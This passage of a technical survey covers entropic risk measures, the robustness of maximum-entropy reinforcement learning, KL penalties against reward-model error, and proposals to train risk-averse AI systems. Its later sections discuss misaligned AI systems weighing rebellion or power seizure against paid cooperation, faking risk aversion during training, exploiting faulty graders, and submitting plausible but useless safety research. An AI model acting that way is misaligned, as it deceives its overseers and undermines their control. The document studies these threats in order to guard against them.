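| Fei and colleagues | total cost | regret | – | ηT |
| Essakine and Vernade | total cost | episodes | ηG | ηG |
| *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* | recursive, discounted | simulator samples | η/(1 − δ) | 2η/(1 − δ) |
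| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* | recursive, discounted | simulator samples | – | η/(1 − δ) |

### A risk measure that is easier to sample

Another option is to replace the exponential criterion with one that small samples can estimate without bias. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define the risk of an action as an average over small random batches of N possible next states. One version mixes the average value in each batch with the highest. With N = 2 and equal weights on the two, the gamble has an average of 3 and an expected maximum of 5.1, which gives a risk of 4.05, so the controller chooses the safe action. Because the risk is an average over batches, any batch of two gives an unbiased estimate of it.

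The method applies this measure at every step and needs a simulator that can draw several next states from the same state and action. Unlike the exponential criterion, the measure is coherent, but the regret bound still grows exponentially with the horizon, through a factor of N^{T−1}. For batches of N = 2 and a horizon of T = 20 steps, that factor is about 524,000. Ruszczyński and Zhang do not prove that such growth is unavoidable.

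## How robust maximum-entropy policies are

Many researchers expect maximum-entropy policies to perform well when costs or dynamics differ from those in training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) tried to prove this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. Their result for costs is exact but covers an odd set of changes, and their result for dynamics is much weaker.

### An adversary who changes the costs

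Suppose the controller announces its policy π. In each state an adversary then picks a distribution q over the actions and changes the cost of action u to

c̃(x, u) = c(x, u) + α log q(u|x).

With finitely many actions, log q is never positive, so the adversary's changes never raise the cost of an action. To maximize the controller's average cost, the adversary lowers the cost of frequent actions slightly and that of rare actions by a lot. Because the KL divergence is never negative, the average of log q under π is highest when q = π. The worst-case average cost is therefore the expected cost minus α times the policy's entropy, which is the MaxEnt objective. Eysenbach and Levine had already proved this in 2019, using older results that connect entropy with games.

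In the running example, the safe action costs 4 and the gamble costs 3 on average. At α = 1 the MaxEnt policy gambles with probability 0.731. The adversary's best reply is a discount of 0.313 on the gamble and 1.313 on the safe action, so that both cost 2.687, the soft value. A controller that always gambles does worse against this adversary, because it gets no discount and pays 3. (The 2019 paper's own example has rewards of 2 and 1, which is the same problem with 5 subtracted from each cost.)

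The adversary's set does not include the original costs, because the discounts cannot all be zero. The MaxEnt policy's actual average cost is 3.269, higher than the "worst case" of 2.687. Eysenbach and Levine therefore warn that MaxEnt is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on. They also found, to their surprise, that for a given reward function a higher temperature makes the set smaller, because the adversary has to give larger discounts.

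### Measuring from a reference policy

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove both oddities by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. As before, a uniform reference over n actions gives the same one-step policy and raises its value by α log n. The adversary may now change the cost of each action by any amounts Δ(u) that satisfy

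Σ_u π_ref(u|x) exp(Δ(u)/α) ≤ 1.

This means that the exponential criterion with η = 1/α, applied to the change in cost of a random reference action, is at most zero. The original costs satisfy this condition, so they are in the set. The set grows with α. In the running example, the adversary raises the gamble's cost from 3 to 3.380 and lowers the safe action's cost from 4 to 3.380. The worst case of 3.380 is now above the actual average of 3.269, as a guarantee should be.

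The adversary can still choose only from a narrow set of cost changes. If it raises the cost of one action, it must lower the cost of another in the same state. With n actions and a uniform reference policy, it cannot raise any cost by more than α log n, which is about 0.23 for ten actions and α = 0.1.

The set may also contain changes that nobody expects. Brekelmans and colleagues train an agent on a grid where it gains 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Beside the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The agent hedges against this by sometimes walking towards the water, which doesn't help a designer who is sure that the water is bad.

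### Changed costs and changed transitions

The adversary in risk-sensitive control changes transition probabilities instead of costs, and it chooses after seeing the controller's action, so randomizing the policy gives no protection against it. The adversary that changes costs knows the policy but has to choose before the controller draws an action, which makes a random policy harder to exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors.

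Suppose the gamble actually goes wrong half the time instead of three times in ten, so its average cost is 5. The MaxEnt policy at α = 1 still gambles with probability 0.731, and its average cost is 4.73. The risk-sensitive controller with η = 0.1 chooses the safe action, which has a cost of 4. This error in the gamble's odds raises its average cost by 2 and lowers no cost, so it lies outside the cost adversary's set at every temperature.

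### A bound for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine do have a theorem about changed dynamics. It takes the logarithm of the reward r = −c, so rewards must be positive. To be robust for r, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward,

r̄ = (1/T) log r(x, u) + (the entropy of the next state, given x and u).

We can write the expected total reward under the changed dynamics p̃ as an average under the original dynamics p, with each trajectory weighted by its probability under p̃ divided by its probability under p. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality then turns each change in the dynamics into a change of log(p̃/p) in the reward, so the argument about the cost adversary applies.

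The adversary has a budget ε. At each state that the policy visits, the distance between the two models is

log Σ_{u, x′} p(x′|x, u)/p̃(x′|x, u),

and the average total over a trajectory must be at most ε. According to the theorem, the worst case within this budget is at least T exp(J), where J is the MaxEnt objective for r̄ at temperature 1. A lemma adds that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a larger entropy weight makes the policy robust to more changes.

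The bound cannot be right as printed. In a two-step problem with deterministic transitions, two equally likely actions and a reward of 1 at each step, the total reward is always 2, or 3.39 with the entropy bonus, yet the printed lower bound is 8. The proof drops a constant when it turns the budget into a penalty. Restoring it gives T exp(J − ε), which is 2 in this example.

For any fixed ε, the MaxEnt policy for r̄ still maximises the corrected bound, so the basic idea holds. But a larger budget now lowers the guarantee, so extra entropy gives robustness to more changes only with a weaker guarantee. The lemma is also weaker than it seems, because a budget equal to the policy's entropy may allow no dynamics at all. With n actions, every p̃, including p itself, is at least T log n away from p, and the policy's total entropy is at most T log n.

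Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge several limits. Their set of changes differs from the KL and H-infinity sets used in robust control, and MaxEnt policies may not be robust to changes in those sets. The pessimistic reward is hard to compute unless the next state is equally random everywhere. With Gaussian noise, the distance is infinite unless the adversary increases the variance. They stress that robustness appears only with relatively large entropy weights.

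### Obstacles, pushes and a moved hole

The 2021 paper's experiments are better evidence of robustness than its theorem. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal and was then tested with a barrier of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the direct route. When trained using soft actor-critic with an entropy weight of 0.01, the arm learned many routes and often went around the barrier. With a weight of 0.00001, which approximates ordinary reinforcement learning, it always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier.

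In another test, Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Policies trained with different entropy weights did equally well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest weight still did well when the displacement was large.

A third task was to insert a peg into a hole, with an optimiser searching for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both methods succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the MaxEnt policy still succeeded, and at larger displacements neither did. In tests that changed the masses of simulated robots, MaxEnt with a large entropy weight did at least as well as two methods from 2019 designed for robustness.

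Adding noise to an ordinary policy does not have the same effect. In a navigation task with costly regions, a noisy version of the ordinary policy could get around a new obstacle, but it also strayed into those regions. The MaxEnt policy was nearly deterministic while passing them and became more random afterwards.

These results support the simple explanation that an agent that knows several routes can use another when one is blocked. They do not directly test the theorem, because the agents trained on standard tasks and the paper describes no logarithmic transformation of their rewards. The experiment on changed rewards is close to circular. Its worst-case reward is r − log π(u|x), whose average is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy, so soft actor-critic wins on nearly the same objective it optimises.

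Eysenbach and Levine also tried to make an agent robust to a set of rewards chosen in advance. They used ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. For each problem, they searched for a single training reward whose robust set contained all five, and ran MaxEnt on it. The resulting policies reached 91 per cent of the best possible worst-case reward on average, compared with 60 per cent for choosing at random and 56 per cent for optimising for the lowest reward of each action. MaxEnt can protect against a chosen set of rewards, but only after someone specifies the set and solves an extra optimisation problem.

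### Tasks that need precision

Learning many routes helps a policy little when only one works. In their 2025 quadrotor study, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. Soft actor-critic had an entropy weight of 0.2, and PPO had no entropy bonus.

| Task | Better method |
|---|---|
| Steering a fast vehicle along a path | PPO |
| Flying a quadrotor along a path | PPO |
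| Walking with a four-legged robot | PPO |
| Balancing a two-link arm upright | soft actor-critic |
| Getting around a wall to a goal | soft actor-critic |
| Hopping on one leg | soft actor-critic |

To find out why soft actor-critic failed, Zhang and colleagues trained a second Q network on the same data without the entropy term. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, this network gave high values to a small range of actions that braked and steered back. The soft Q values were higher for an action that took the vehicle further off the path, because the agent could act more randomly in the states there. The agent had therefore collected enough data to identify the corrective actions, but the entropy term made it prefer a different one.

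Tuning the temperature automatically helped on some of these tasks, but the algorithm did not outperform PPO. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that switches to the ordinary Q values wherever the two networks disagree strongly. It mostly corrected the behaviour of the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is good evidence about the cause. They do not propose it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two networks across all actions is unrealistic in large problems.

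Limits on the form of the policy can make the problem worse. In one small example with a good state and a bad state, the exact soft values, written as costs, are 0.60 for the good state and 0.30 for the bad one, so the bad state already has the advantage. Soft actor-critic uses a bell-shaped distribution over actions, which poorly fits the good state's narrow band of successful actions. With the distributions it learned, the costs rose to 1.70 and 0.49, which widened the bad state's advantage.

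The same bias helps when an agent would otherwise stop exploring too early. In the task with the wall, each step towards the goal earns a reward, so PPO moved up to the wall and stayed there. Soft actor-critic kept trying other actions and found a way around it.

### Noisy observations

A policy can also fail because its sensors are noisy. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues tested the effect of observation noise in 2025 on two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. For each system, they trained ten PPO models without noise at each of five initial entropy weights. They then added noise to the observations and measured the increase in cost as a fraction of the noise-free cost.

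On the Lorenz system, robustness kept improving as the initial entropy weight increased. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it improved up to a point and then got worse, especially at the largest weight. More entropy therefore does not always make a policy more robust, even to the kind of disturbance it helps with.

The study also examined whether the smoothness of the networks could explain their robustness. The product of the norms of a network's layers limits how sharply its output can change with its input. If that limit is low, a small error in the observation can change the action only a little. On the Lorenz system, the product fell as the entropy weight rose. On the other system, it fell at first, then rose as robustness declined. This correlation across trained models does not prove that smoother networks caused the improvement.

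The entropy weight in these experiments fell to zero after a quarter of the training, and from then on the models minimised ordinary cost. Any lasting benefit came from how the early randomness had affected the course of training. Eysenbach and Levine's theorems do not explain that benefit, because they concern the MaxEnt objective itself. In the pendulum experiment described earlier, standard soft actor-critic performed poorly with a longer pendulum, which also shows that the entropy bonus does not protect against every change.

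### Errors in the reward

In language-model fine-tuning, the main purpose of a KL penalty is to limit the harm from errors in the reward model. Let U be a response's score, V its true quality and X = U − V the error. Applying the variational formula to X, with η = 1/α and the reference model's own responses as the base distribution, gives for every policy π

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − α D(π‖π_ref) − ρ_{1/α}(X).

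The first two terms on the right are the training objective, so the true quality can fall short of that objective by at most the exponential criterion of the error. For normal errors with mean zero and variance σ², this bound is σ²/(2α). This is the same guarantee as for the cost adversary, with the error as the increase in cost.

If the error has an upper tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the last term is infinite, so there is no guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but almost no improvement in true quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

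For example, suppose the chance of an error above c is 1/c³ for every c ≥ 1. Under the reference model, an error above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises that probability to one in 100,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference, adds 15 to its average score at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.024. The policy differs from the reference in about one response in 100,000, so users would see almost no improvement.

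Light-tailed errors are less harmful if they are independent of true quality. When true quality V and error X are independent and normal with equal variances, the optimal policy raises both equally, so half of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero.

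Independence matters, though. In one of their examples, quality is a standard normal variable. Responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, have errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. If one keeps only responses with very high scores, nearly all of them are middling responses with lucky errors. Their average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but within the middle band a better response is still more likely to reach a high score.)

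Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores given by two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores on random text. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence found one per cent of the time would add about 0.02 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

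These tests suggest light tails but do not establish them, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. However, Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that true quality falls when training pushes a reward model's score too high, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why fine-tuning works as well as it does.

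Other policies also score as highly as the harmful ones in the theorem, so training may not find the harmful ones. Bounding the score rules them out, but clipping a reward can introduce a new error. For instance, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

An agent can still exploit a faulty automatic checker when the score is bounded. Suppose one response wrongly passes the checker and scores 1, every other response scores 0, and the reference policy produces the passing response one time in a million. With a KL penalty of weight α, the optimal policy produces that response with a probability of about 2 per cent at α = 0.1 and 99.8 per cent at α = 0.05.

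## Exponential utility as a safety measure for AI agents

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a language model, but it does not make the model cautious about its own gambles. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be cautious in this way. They recommend aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over the resources a system controls, such as money and computing power. If the system turned out to have goals its developers did not intend, it would still prefer a likely small payment to a small chance of seizing power, so the developers could pay it to cooperate.

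An AI system without risk aversion would need an absurdly large offer to cooperate. Suppose it maximizes the expected number of paperclips it makes, and can make them in proportion to its resources. If it thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the whole universe, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. It would also have little reason to believe such an offer.

### The price of cooperation

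The proposed utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−ηw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. (Thornley and MacAskill write α for η.) A gamble's certainty equivalent is then −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηw)], the exponential criterion with wealth in place of cost. Their main example has η = 0.01, which is a risk tolerance of $100.

Suppose a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5 and bring in an arbitrarily large sum, while failure would leave the system with nothing. If it cooperates, the developers have promised it x dollars, and it thinks they will pay with probability 0.51. The utility of an enormous sum is practically 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. The system therefore cooperates if

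0.51(1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires exp(−0.01x) to be below 1/51, so x must exceed 100 log 51, or 393.2. A promise of $394 is enough.

The sum is small because an even chance of unlimited wealth has a certainty equivalent of only 100 log 2, or $69. Beyond a few hundred dollars, extra money adds almost no utility, and the system cares mainly about its chance of getting paid. If a rebellion succeeds with probability s and the developers pay with probability p, the payment has to exceed

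(1/η) log(p/(p − s)).

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that developers pay | Payment needed at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | $70 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | $393 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | $622 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | $460 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | no amount is enough |

If the system discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens to thousands of times the minimum, because the estimates may be wrong and future AI systems may be owed fair pay. They also advise paying every running copy, since copies may not care about each other's money.

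### Too little aversion and too much

The payment is inversely proportional to η. At η = 0.000001 it is about $3.93 million, which Thornley and MacAskill put at $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. They argue that this could still be affordable for a system whose work is worth far more. With a risk tolerance of $1 million, such a system is almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums. It is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001, but it values an even chance of gaining the universe at only $693,000.

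A very high η makes rebellion even less attractive but encourages petty theft. Suppose the system can either cooperate, with a 51 per cent chance of getting $394, or steal $10, with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. At η = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. At η = 0.1, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so the system steals. It switches to stealing at η ≈ 0.072, because above that value $10 provides so much of the available utility that the extra $384 cannot make up for the lower chance of success.

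### Why exponential utility

The calculation depends on utility having an upper limit. Without one, some prize would be large enough to make rebellion worthwhile, however small the chance of success. Other utility functions have an upper limit too, but exponential utility also has the shift property, so a system does not become bolder as it accumulates wealth.

The shift property also makes correct behaviour easier to reward. Trainers can offer a choice between $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10, and calculate which option is correct without knowing how much the system already has, how much it expects to receive, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own.

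Thornley and MacAskill also propose adding payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. After each reward, the trainers pay the system enough to raise its utility by a fixed multiple of that reward. Total utility then rises in proportion to total reward, so the same policies maximise the expected value of both. If the system starts with zero wealth, η = 0.01, and each success should add 0.1 to utility, the first success earns $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. The tenth would require an infinite payment, so trainers have to cap the rewards or use a smaller multiple. The method gives the right incentives, but a system that ignored the money and cared only about reward would behave identically during training.

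The remaining argument is about whether these preferences are stable, since a system that prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe might reconsider. Thornley and MacAskill reply that its preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Repeating a gamble doesn't change its preferences either. For independent gambles, the average of a product of exponentials is the product of the averages, so certainty equivalents add. If one gamble is worse than the safe option, a hundred independent copies are worse than taking the safe option a hundred times. With many other utility functions, an agent that refuses a single favourable gamble accepts a long series of them.

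These arguments show that a CARA system would have no inconsistency to repair, but not that training would produce such a system. A rational system that values paperclips in proportion to their number, and knows how to turn money into paperclips, would be risk-neutral about money. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change its goals, its beliefs or its rationality. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that its goals would change, because false beliefs or irrational choices would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

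### Cautious preferences and random choices

Maximum-entropy training adds randomness to a system's choices but does not make the system risk-averse. A risk-neutral system with an entropy bonus still values a 50% chance of gaining everything at half the value of gaining it for certain, so at any ordinary temperature it almost always rebels. MaxEnt policies are robust largely because they learn several ways to do a task, which does not prevent rebellion.

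Randomness can also undo the effect of risk aversion. At η = 0.01, rebellion has a certainty equivalent of $69.31, while cooperating for a 51 per cent chance of $394 has one of $69.33. A system that always takes the better option cooperates, but a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of $10 over these two values rebels about half the time. A larger payment barely helps, because a 51 per cent chance of any sum is worth at most $71.33, and the system would still rebel 45 per cent of the time. Making the promise more credible helps far more. If the system were 99 per cent sure of receiving the $394, the chance of rebellion would fall below one in a trillion.

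A quantilizer, another proposed kind of cautious agent, picks at random from the best few per cent of actions under some reference distribution. In a reply to readers, Forethought points out that CARA, unlike quantilization, is compatible with maximising expected utility, and that training a quantilizer remains an open problem.

### The risk attitudes of current models

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse, but this does not make them CARA agents. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model gives up for certainty. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick were close to risk-neutral at all stakes. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5 per cent at $10 to about 15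 per cent at $10 million.

A CARA agent's premium would rise much faster. For an even chance of double or nothing, a 5 per cent premium at an average value of $10 corresponds to η = 0.01, and a 15 per cent premium at $10 million corresponds to η ≈ 0.00000003. So these models' absolute risk aversion falls steeply as the stakes rise, but the proposal requires it to stay constant.

### From small stakes to astronomical ones

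Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, but seizing power would be an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to large ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices with prizes up to $100. They then tested it on far larger prizes, up to 98 orders of magnitude above those in training, with a note that the largest sums stood for correspondingly large amounts of resources. In each test, the "Cooperate" option was best at η = 0.01, but a riskier option had a higher average value.

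| Method | What it does | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | trains on worked CARA answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | the same, with some questions whose best options tie exactly | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity | 39% |

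Other models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families gave similar results. A separate model, trained to score answers, ranked reasoning with the correct degree of risk aversion above the alternatives 99.6 per cent of the time, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion does not yet generalise consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even with the best methods, the model chose the risky option about 30 per cent of the time.

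The test may also overstate how far a *preference* has generalized. The worked answers show how to do a calculation, and exp(−0.01x) is practically zero for any gain of $10,000 or more, so a model that has learned the arithmetic can apply it at any scale. Because the prizes were hypothetical, the results are also weak evidence of what a model would do with a real opportunity.

### Training a cautious character

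Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil a general disposition instead. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of eight to thirteen statements about the model's character, for example that it is risk-averse about its own resources but not timid. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The student wrote answers without seeing the constitution, and training reduced the KL divergence between its word probabilities and the teacher's. The 960 training situations were open-ended and included none of the numerical menus used in the tests.

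The students were Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B. On the standard menus, both Gemma students came close to their prompted teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. The order reversed when the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing numbers with words like "likely". In these formats, the best students on the two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on benchmark questions. The directly trained Gemma models did as well as the Gemma students or better.

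Statements of identity worked better than rules written for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made results worse. The amount of training mattered most. The Gemma models changed little over the first two million or so tokens and then improved sharply.

The training had side effects. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Power-seeking changed modestly, and the measured desire for survival rose in some models and fell in others. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'. Dhoot and colleagues warn against using this training as a safety layer until researchers understand such side effects.

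The Gemma-4-31B student also became too cautious. It answered without calculating and was over-cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. A separate test for over-caution is harder to interpret because, in one of its questions, a risk-neutral model would also choose the supposedly over-cautious option. That option has an average value of $1,670, compared with $614 for the correct one.

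The target itself is extreme when losses are possible. In another question, a system with $70,000 in the bank chooses between two gambles:

- a 14 per cent chance of losing everything, and otherwise a gain of $28,000;
- a 22 per cent chance of losing everything, and otherwise a gain of $890,000.

At η = 0.01 the first is correct, because only the chance of ruin matters. But its certainty equivalent is a loss of $69,803, so the system would give up almost its whole balance to avoid either gamble. Clients would not want that attitude in a system managing their savings. Under the constitution, the model should therefore follow users' own risk preferences when handling their money. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to hedge-fund traders, who may be cautious with their own wealth but whose contracts encourage them to take more risk with the fund's.

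### Systems that expect to win

No payment works if the system thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the developers are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill concede that extremely powerful systems might be that confident, but argue that weaker ones will come first and will suspect that an apparent opportunity to rebel is a test. Developers could pay these weaker systems to reveal their goals and to help align their successors. A system with η = 0.01 and a guaranteed salary worth $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97 per cent. The scheme therefore gives developers time, and its value depends on how they use it.

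Another worry is that a system that already has large ambitions and knows it is in training might fake risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil the trait before a system gets that far. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously. Such fast learning is only weak evidence that the risk aversion is real, because a system faking it would also choose cautiously in small gambles.

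### Lost warning shots

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious systems would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would get no warning shots. MacAskill replied that a system could provide compelling evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment, which would warn people in a similar way without causing damage. For example, developers could give a system $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spends the money on something else.

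A foiled attempt to seize power would probably alarm governments much more than a misspent $100. But people can get that evidence only from a system that assigns some probability to success, and its attempt might succeed.

### Catastrophes and threats

Exponential utility has no lower limit. At η = 0.01, a $2,000 loss has a utility of about −485 million. An agent with this utility would turn down an almost certain fortune if it came with a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. It might therefore seek power to prevent catastrophes.

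Thornley and MacAskill reply that, for such a system, softening a catastrophe is almost as good as preventing it. In their example, cooperating leaves a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, while rebelling lowers it to 10 per cent because a successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe. If the system cooperates, it has a 0.51 probability of receiving $394, which would divide the disutility of the catastrophe by exp(3.94), or about 51. Cooperating is therefore as bad as an unsoftened catastrophe with probability 0.098 + 0.102/51, which is just under 10 per cent, so the system cooperates. This assumes that it can still spend the money on something it values during the catastrophe. They also advise against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, since such a system might try to end humanity to rule out even worse fates.

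An outsider could exploit the same risk aversion by threatening harm unless the system helps. Suppose the threatened loss is worth $3,000, and the system would forfeit a guaranteed $800 salary by giving in. If giving in removed the danger completely, the system would comply even if refusing carried only a one-in-a-million chance of the loss. If some danger remained, it would comply only if refusing made the harm more than exp(8), or about 3,000, times as likely. This condition is hard to meet because the message may be a test, and the outsider may punish a system that complied or fail to punish one that refused. Developers have an advantage over the outsider because they can observe the system more closely and have a record of paying, but they lose this advantage if the threatened harm would also make the salary worthless.

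Outside *offers* are less of a problem. If the system thinks its developers will pay $394 with probability 0.51 and an outsider will pay with probability 0.5, it stays with the developers however much the outsider offers.

### Work that is hard to grade

Payment encourages good work only if the buyer can recognise it. Safety research is hard to evaluate, so a misaligned system might produce plausible but useless research and still be paid. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, criticism by other AI systems, and bonuses that developers pay once they can judge the results. With the earlier probabilities and a five-year wait, the necessary bonus would be about $633. The system must think it is more likely to be paid for good work than to either rebel successfully or be paid for bad work.

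However, a generous salary can weaken the incentive from a bonus. A secure salary worth $800 gives a utility of 0.9997, so no bonus can add more than about 0.0003. The system would therefore give up any bonus to avoid an extra 0.04 per cent chance of losing the salary. If honest research sometimes looks suspicious or brings unwelcome news, a well-paid system has a reason to avoid it, and paying hundreds of times the minimum makes that reason stronger.
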